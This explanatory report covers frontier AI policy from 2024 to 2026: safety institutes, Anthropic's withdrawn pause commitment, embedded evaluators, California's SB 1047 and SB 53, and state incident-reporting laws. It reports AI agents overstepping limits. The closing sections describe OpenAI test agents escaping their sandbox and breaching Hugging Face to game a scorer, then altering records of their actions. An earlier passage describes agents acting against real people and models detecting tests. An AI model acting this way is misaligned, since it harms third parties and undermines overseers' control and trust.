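Both institutes later dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the government said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department presented it as industry's main contact for voluntary testing and told it to guard against burdensome regulation by other countries. The changes probably hurt testing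 for dangerous capabilities less than the new names suggest, since both institutes still cover weapons and cyberattacks.

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly run evaluation could itself do harm. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

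### Which promises became duties

Companies' promises to test their models and publish frameworks have become legal duties. The EU requires testing for models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, including the thresholds, and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement.

The commitment to stop has mostly remained voluntary. None of these laws sets a capability threshold of its own or automatically halts training when a model reaches one. A company can therefore usually loosen its threshold by revising its own policy.

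### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and no longer contained the commitment to pause. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes non-binding safety goals for itself and promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

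Anthropic said it made the change because the tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, US politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report that found protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Musk had made the same argument to the governors in 2017.

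These difficulties are real, but most were foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is worth little if the company drops it once it becomes hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitment broken, and that some now doubt the worth of any such promise from a developer. Anthropic did keep the policy's other main function, making its staff build safeguards before a release. It revised the policy at least four more times by July.

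### Models that recognise tests, and tests that run out

Shevlane and colleagues had listed situational awareness, which includes the ability to tell a test from real use, as a dangerous capability. Such awareness is now common in leading models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

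Models' ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for tests of inclination than for tests of capability. Good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. In a capability test, a model might deliberately do badly, but if it succeeds at a dangerous task, the result is valid whether or not it recognised the test. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by making them more realistic, for example by fixing inconsistent data or tool responses. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where there is no artificial scenario to detect.

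Capability tests become too easy as models improve. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks by November 2026. Testers need tasks that the best models still fail, and at this length, having one person attempt a task for comparison takes more than three working days.

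Long tasks that a computer can grade cover only part of what matters. METR added tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People have to grade such work, which makes the tests slower and the scores easier to dispute.

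### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers let outside assessors examine more than test scores. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but the company can require redactions.

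METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust, though they now have METR's word as well as Anthropic's.

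The assessment also bears on one of Anthropic's thresholds, which the company will meet when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed it already (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). People can disagree about whether a company has met even a numerical threshold like this one, because someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

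OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* had pointed out in January that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The new agreements limit that influence but don't end it, because each company still negotiates the terms with its assessors.

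## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the disclosure law of 2025

State senator Scott Wiener needed two attempts to turn companies' safety promises into California law. His first bill, SB 1047, would have made developers take reasonable care to stop their largest models from causing a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. Both bills used the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, and they differ mainly in what they require of developers above it.

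### Which models and harms SB 1047 covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a *covered model* as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and those operations cost more than $10 million.

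The bill's $100 million cost condition could have exempted some training runs above 10^26 operations. On Jack Clark's 2024 assumptions, renting H100 chips for 10^26 operations cost about $69 million before any allowance for mishaps, so the bill would have applied only from about 1.4 × 10^26. On B200 chips at $3 an hour, it would have applied from about 2.2 × 10^26. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the $100 million would have changed only with inflation. As computing got cheaper, the bill would have exempted larger and larger training runs. That would have been good for small companies, but it is an odd result if better algorithms are also making cheap models more capable.

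The bill was meant to prevent *critical harms*, which it defined as:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
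- other grave harms of comparable severity

The 2024 bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm from a model's repeating a public textbook.

### What developers would have had to do

Before training began, the bill would have required the developer to protect the model against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have set out the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the state's attorney general could have asked for the full one.

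Once the model existed, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The ban therefore covered internal deployment, which many proposals of the time did not restrict.

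The bill would have required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and a senior executive to sign an annual statement about it. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

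The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, on top of any damages.

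Under the bill, a developer that took reasonable care could have had an accident without breaking the law. A court would have judged that care by the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similar models. The comparison would have given each company a reason not to fall behind its rivals on safety, but it would have achieved little if all of them were lax.

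### What came out of the bill before it passed

Wiener had already given up a good deal by then. An analysis from June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes a version with several provisions that were missing from the text the legislature passed at the end of August:

- A Frontier Model Division, a new state office, would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and published anonymised safety reports.
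- Developers' protocols had to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final text required reasonable care instead.
- From 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.
- Developers and cluster operators had to publish their prices and avoid unlawful discrimination between customers.
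- The attorney general could explicitly ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights.

The second change, from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, was probably the most important. Reasonable assurance is a standard for the result, and in 2024 nobody could have given much assurance about a model more capable than any yet built. Courts have long applied reasonable care, which is a standard for the developer's conduct, in negligence cases.

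Some changes did not weaken the bill. The annual audits were to begin two years earlier than the certificates would have, although the auditors no longer needed accreditation. The amended bill kept a Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine. A new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning would have protected companies that spent less than that adapting someone else's model.

### The arguments over SB 1047

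The Assembly committee called the bill's requirements the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect. It pointed out that the bill created no licence, affected only very expensive models, and required risk assessments that resembled procedures the developers already claimed to follow. This was a strong argument because developers had made similar promises in Seoul that May, and if they meant them, the law should have added little to their work. The committee also quoted a public letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

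The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed the bill. A common criticism concerned the threshold, a number of operations that the state agency could change but not replace with another measure. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), critics argued that the bill might in time have covered routine development while missing smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training.

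Developers who publish their weights had a different worry, because anybody can modify a published model and the bill required reasonable care to prevent harm from "covered model derivatives" as well as from the original. The committee partly answered this concern by noting that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, so downloaded copies would contain no kill switch. But a developer would still have had to consider, before publishing, what strangers might do with the model. Supporters could reply that the bill was meant to require this, since nobody can recall a published model.

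The final text was also unclear about which modified copies it covered. Read literally, its definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less. This may have been a drafting error, but it would have given lawyers grounds to dispute the definition in the first case over an open model.

The bill's flexibility was a problem too. Toner and Fist's workshops had found in 2023 that experts did not agree on a set of tests a law could require. SB 1047 avoided specifying tests by letting developers choose them and leaving courts to judge those choices, so a company could not have been sure it had done enough until after something had gone wrong.

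### The veto

Newsom cited the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models as a main reason for his veto. In his veto message, which the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprints, he argued that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. The European Commission had started from a similar view in 2021, when it proposed to regulate AI by its intended purpose.

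Taken alone, the point about false security supports a wider law. If small models can be dangerous, leaving large ones unregulated too does not make anybody safer. It is a stronger objection to heavy duties than to light ones, because a law presented as preventing catastrophes encourages more complacency than one that only requires companies to disclose what they are doing. Even so, Newsom later signed a bill with the same compute threshold, and its strictest duties apply only to companies that also have large revenues.

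In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach to regulation might well be warranted if it was based on evidence. He then asked three academics to determine what the evidence supported.

### The California Report and "trust but verify"

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill, but Wiener based much of his second one on its principles.

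Bommasani and colleagues started from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act early may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. Musk had described the danger of acting too late to the governors in 2017. The researchers proposed rules designed to produce evidence. If companies must disclose their tests, safeguards and failures, officials can learn whether stricter rules are necessary. Disclosure also requires little extra work, because companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

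AI developers' disclosures were patchy at the time. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for measures to reduce risk, and 15 per cent for the effects of models in use.

"Trust but verify" describes the two halves of the proposal. Developers know their models best, so policy should use their expertise. They also profit from the models, so somebody else should be able to check their claims. The report draws this lesson partly from tobacco and oil companies, which knew much more from their internal research than the public did about the harm their products caused. It does not accuse AI companies of the same conduct, but says that disclosure alone is often not enough for accountability.

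Verification would come from outside evaluators and whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. They discussed a legal *safe harbour* to protect such research, a measure that more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in an open letter.

The report's own revision is some evidence for its approach. The final version in June included new material on biological and other risks that was not in the March draft, and much of it came from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published about their own models. OpenAI, for instance, had reported in April that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The group could cite this material only because the companies had chosen to publish it, and no US law required them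 to continue.

The report advises against basing thresholds on training compute alone, partly because newer models do more of their computing after training, when they answer questions. It also cautions against thresholds based on general measures of company size, which could miss a small company with an influential model, such as China's DeepSeek, and cover a huge company from another industry that is only trying out AI.

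### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the vetoed 2024 bill, it has no condition about the cost of training. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning qualifies, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

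The answer is probably different if a second company does the reinforcement learning, because the law defines a *frontier developer* as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, and neither company has used that many. Under the EU's guidelines, however, the second company would be the provider of a model with presumed systemic risk.

A frontier developer becomes a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. By adding this revenue test, Wiener's new bill followed the California Report's advice not to rely on compute alone, but the report had cautioned against this kind of measure. The test also makes the main duties apply to fewer companies, whereas the report's concern about compute was that it would miss some dangerous models.

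These risks involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

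A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its security and its handling of risks from internal use. The law does not prescribe the content, so a company could presumably write that it makes little use of outside assessors and still comply. But the company must follow its published framework and can be fined for a breach.

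A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. SB 53 would let a developer drop a commitment like the one Anthropic withdrew from its own policy in February 2026, as long as the developer explained why.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller companies need only give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

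SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Developers must send these confidential summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. SB 1047 would have banned internal use that posed an unreasonable risk, but SB 53 only requires developers to tell the state about the risks they have assessed.

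**Whistleblowers.** Frontier developers cannot punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it, each month, what they have done about the report.

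The law gives employees another advantage. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a company may break its own safety policy without breaking any law, and many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 makes such a breach illegal for large developers, so employees outside the safety teams can report it under California's older whistleblower law.

**Penalties.** SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it. These developers have annual revenue above $500 million by definition, so the maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU's fines can reach 3 per cent. Frontier developers with lower revenues also have duties under SB 53 but do not face the civil penalty.

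All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, a term the law defines quite narrowly.

### What the legislature cut from SB 53

SB 53 was stricter two months before it passed. The committee's first analysis of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025) and its second analysis, from September, make it possible to follow the changes:

| | After the committee's amendments of July 2025 | As enacted |
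|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Updates to the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
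| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law broader. Removing the audit requirement looks like the most serious change, because audits were the main way to verify what companies published. But audits would not have begun until 2030, a date the committee had chosen to give a young auditing industry time to grow, so the cut has made no practical difference yet. The legislature could still restore the requirement before then.

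The enacted law covers fewer models than the July version did. Under the July version, a developer came under the law by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, and then had to consider its smaller models too. It could leave out of its protocol those that posed no material catastrophic risk, but had to explain how it did so. The enacted law excludes every model below the threshold and doesn't require the developer to explain. Newsom had warned about this gap in his veto. The whistleblower rules are a partial exception because they still let a frontier developer's safety staff report dangers from its smaller models.

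The attorney general's power to update the definitions would have included replacing an outdated compute threshold without a vote of the legislature, whereas the Department of Technology can only recommend a new one. Extending the law to less wealthy developers, or to those well behind the frontier, would still have required the legislature to pass a new law.

Some smaller cuts also reduced what the public can learn. The July bill would have required developers to disclose how much time and access they gave outside evaluators before release, whether the evaluators were independent, and what restrictions they worked under. The enacted law requires developers to disclose only the extent of the evaluators' involvement. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's 2026 assessment of the company, which shows why the restrictions matter. The legislature also dropped a duty to explain any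 decision to release a model that would pose a catastrophic risk.

These cuts did not satisfy the main business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the committee that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. They also argued that the law should look at a model's risk and not its developer's size, a position that the California Report, which they quoted, does support. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without it, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

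### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the summer of 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. As first passed, the RAISE Act was much tougher on violations than SB 53, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. It became law late that year, and New York later amended it to be closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026).

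The three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains. The main difference is that Illinois requires independent audits of large frontier developers.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Enacted in late 2025, then amended | Enacted in mid-2026 |
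| Scope | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Nearly the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, as first passed | Yes |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No | Yes |

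All three states also let developers meet some of their duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). No comprehensive federal law exists yet, so the three states may end up setting the national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. If they do, the audits that California dropped could reach Californian companies through Illinois's law.

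### Did disclosure come first, or instead?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If a legislature had written specific biology tests into law in 2024, most of the quick ones would have been outdated within two years because leading models could pass them. A duty to publish whatever tests a company uses does not go out of date in this way. Brookings, another think tank, presents disclosure as a way to gather the information that later AI policy will need.

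Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 became law, ending what The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* calls "a years-long lobbying battle". It also gave other states a model to copy. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts now provide for published safety frameworks too, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around them.

The argument that California traded safety away starts with the releases that SB 1047 would have prohibited. SB 53 does not forbid a developer to release a model it believes could cause a catastrophe, as long as the developer's own framework allows the release and it reports its assessment honestly. The law relies on companies to decide how much risk is too much, and it gives officials no power to stop a model if they read an alarming report about it.

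Supporters of disclosure can reasonably reply that in 2024 there were no agreed tests for deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, and that a court might have had to settle the question after a disaster. That justifies giving up the ban and the liability, but not the cuts to SB 53 itself, most of which reduced the amount or reliability of the evidence that disclosure was supposed to produce. The legislature kept most of the trust in the California Report's "trust but verify" formula but much less of the verification. A state that wants to learn before it regulates has good reason to protect contractors who report problems, to ask what restrictions evaluators worked under, and to let outsiders check the results.

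How much this matters depends partly on how officials apply the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study of SB 53's first year, treats that as important well beyond California (Ziosi et al., 2026). Cuéllar and one of the California Report's two lead writers helped write the study, so it is not an outside assessment. Newsom no longer seems to think that disclosure is enough. In November 2026 he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and an emergency power to shut AI systems down, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*.

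## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

California's SB 53 requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state, usually within 15 days. New York, Illinois and the EU have passed similar requirements. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that runs an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office, but California officials concluded that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

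### What incident reporting took from aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and only just missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes names before sharing reports. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days usually escapes a penalty, unless a crime or an accident was involved. Near misses are much more common than crashes, and the people involved survive to explain what went wrong.

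AI researchers borrowed the idea. When Brundage and colleagues wrote their 2020 report, the Partnership on AI was building an incident database, which opened to the public that November with more than 1,000 reports. Sean McGregor, who led the project, argued that AI companies kept repeating each other's mistakes because they had no shared record of failures like aviation's. But the reports were mostly news articles, so the database would not include near misses that companies kept to themselves.

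Incident reporting appeals to lawmakers because it deals with events that have already happened and so needs no forecast. A compute threshold relies on a prediction that larger models will be more dangerous, and a capability test relies on a prediction about what somebody could do with the model. A legislator who thinks the talk of catastrophe is exaggerated can still agree that companies should report incidents.

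Supporters hoped incident reporting would help prevent harm as well as record it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* said it would let governments intervene before problems "escalate into catastrophic outcomes". In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature described reporting as a way to notice emerging advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. Both aims depend on officials learning of minor failures before a serious one occurs.

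Aviation has advantages here that AI still lacks. Countries agree on what counts as an accident and what counts as a serious incident, a separate category for events that were nearly accidents. In the US, an independent board investigates crashes and can take possession of the wreckage and the flight recorders. People who report mistakes get some protection from punishment.

AI incident reporting has no agreed definitions, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes proposals with different and even conflicting goals. According to that paper, only China and the EU had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. No standing body investigates AI incidents the way the aviation board investigates crashes. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation and exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it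 doesn't offer developers leniency for reporting promptly.

### What developers must report, and how fast

Only the EU and California duties applied in July 2026, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline as New York and essentially the same definition of an incident as New York and California.

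| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same | Serious incident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The state office that administers the Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
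| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |

The California report is short. The developer gives the date, describes the event plainly, explains why it qualifies, and says whether it involved internal use of a model. It can add information later. In an emergency, the 24-hour notice goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year, and New York will do the same from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

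New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but it may start later. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. A company that takes two weeks to make that determination could therefore report at about the same time in both states.

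The EU Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act requires reporting "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days from learning that its model was involved to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

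### How much SB 53 leaves out

The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if someone is killed or injured as a result
- actual harm from one of the catastrophic risks that the law defines
- a frontier model escaping control, if this kills or injures someone
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

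Three of the four clauses require someone to have been harmed. The clause on catastrophic risk probably sets the highest bar, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Under the clause on weights, a developer whose model was copied by thieves would have no duty to tell the state until they had hurt someone with it, even if it were the most capable model in the world.

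The legislature added the words "death or bodily injury" to the definition late, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. An earlier California State Senate press release from Wiener's office listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the reportable events but did not mention injury. The definition in the whistleblower section is slightly different and also counts theft of a model's weights if it damages property. The difference looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

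Under the vetoed SB 1047, officials would have heard about near misses. The bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model acted on its own and not at a user's request. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm, and only its clause on deception can apply earlier.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and had not given them direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models nevertheless reached the internet and got into part of Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for material that would help them cheat on the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release.

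Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the following dates:

- **8 July:** The main part of the attack began. It peaked between 11 and 13 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected its own data.
- **19 July:** An internal monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity.
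- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI said so publicly.

The deadlines in all these laws depend on what the developer knows, so none could have started before about 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A reporting duty depends on the developer's monitoring, which was poor in this case. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion first and could have used California's channel for reports from the public, but it did not yet know whose agents it was dealing with.

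OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The company gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

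METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce answers by cheating, but the scorer might have rejected those answers. In July, OpenAI had written that the models broke in to obtain solutions to the test. The investigation also found that some of the agents altered the records of their own actions.

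This is a good argument for independent investigation, since OpenAI was sincere in its first account, as far as anyone knows, and still got the motive partly wrong. But the investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. The company chose the investigators and the dates they could examine, whereas an airline has no such choice after a crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones more deeply.

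### Which of California's conditions the breach failed to meet

State officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Commentators have suggested several reasons: the models were still in testing, they might not have been above the compute threshold, and nobody was hurt. The text of the law supports the last reason.

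SB 53 has no general exemption for models in testing. A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", whether or not it has released the model, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The legislature evidently expected some incidents to happen inside companies. Coverage could be less clear for a model partway through training, which may not yet have used enough compute to count as a frontier model.

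The reporting duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI's account doesn't include the training compute for either model. At least one of them probably exceeded the threshold, because xAI's Grok 3 is thought to have passed it in early 2025. The amount of compute would matter only if the breach otherwise qualified as a critical safety incident.

The clause on stolen or altered weights did not apply. The agents broke into another company's systems, but OpenAI's disclosure does not describe any theft of a frontier model's weights, and there were no reported deaths or injuries.

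The behaviour in the breach closely matches SB 53's description of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the damage was far below the law's thresholds of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion.

OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but the loss-of-control clause did not apply because it covers only a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If the same agents had disrupted a hospital's systems and a patient had died as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the incident.

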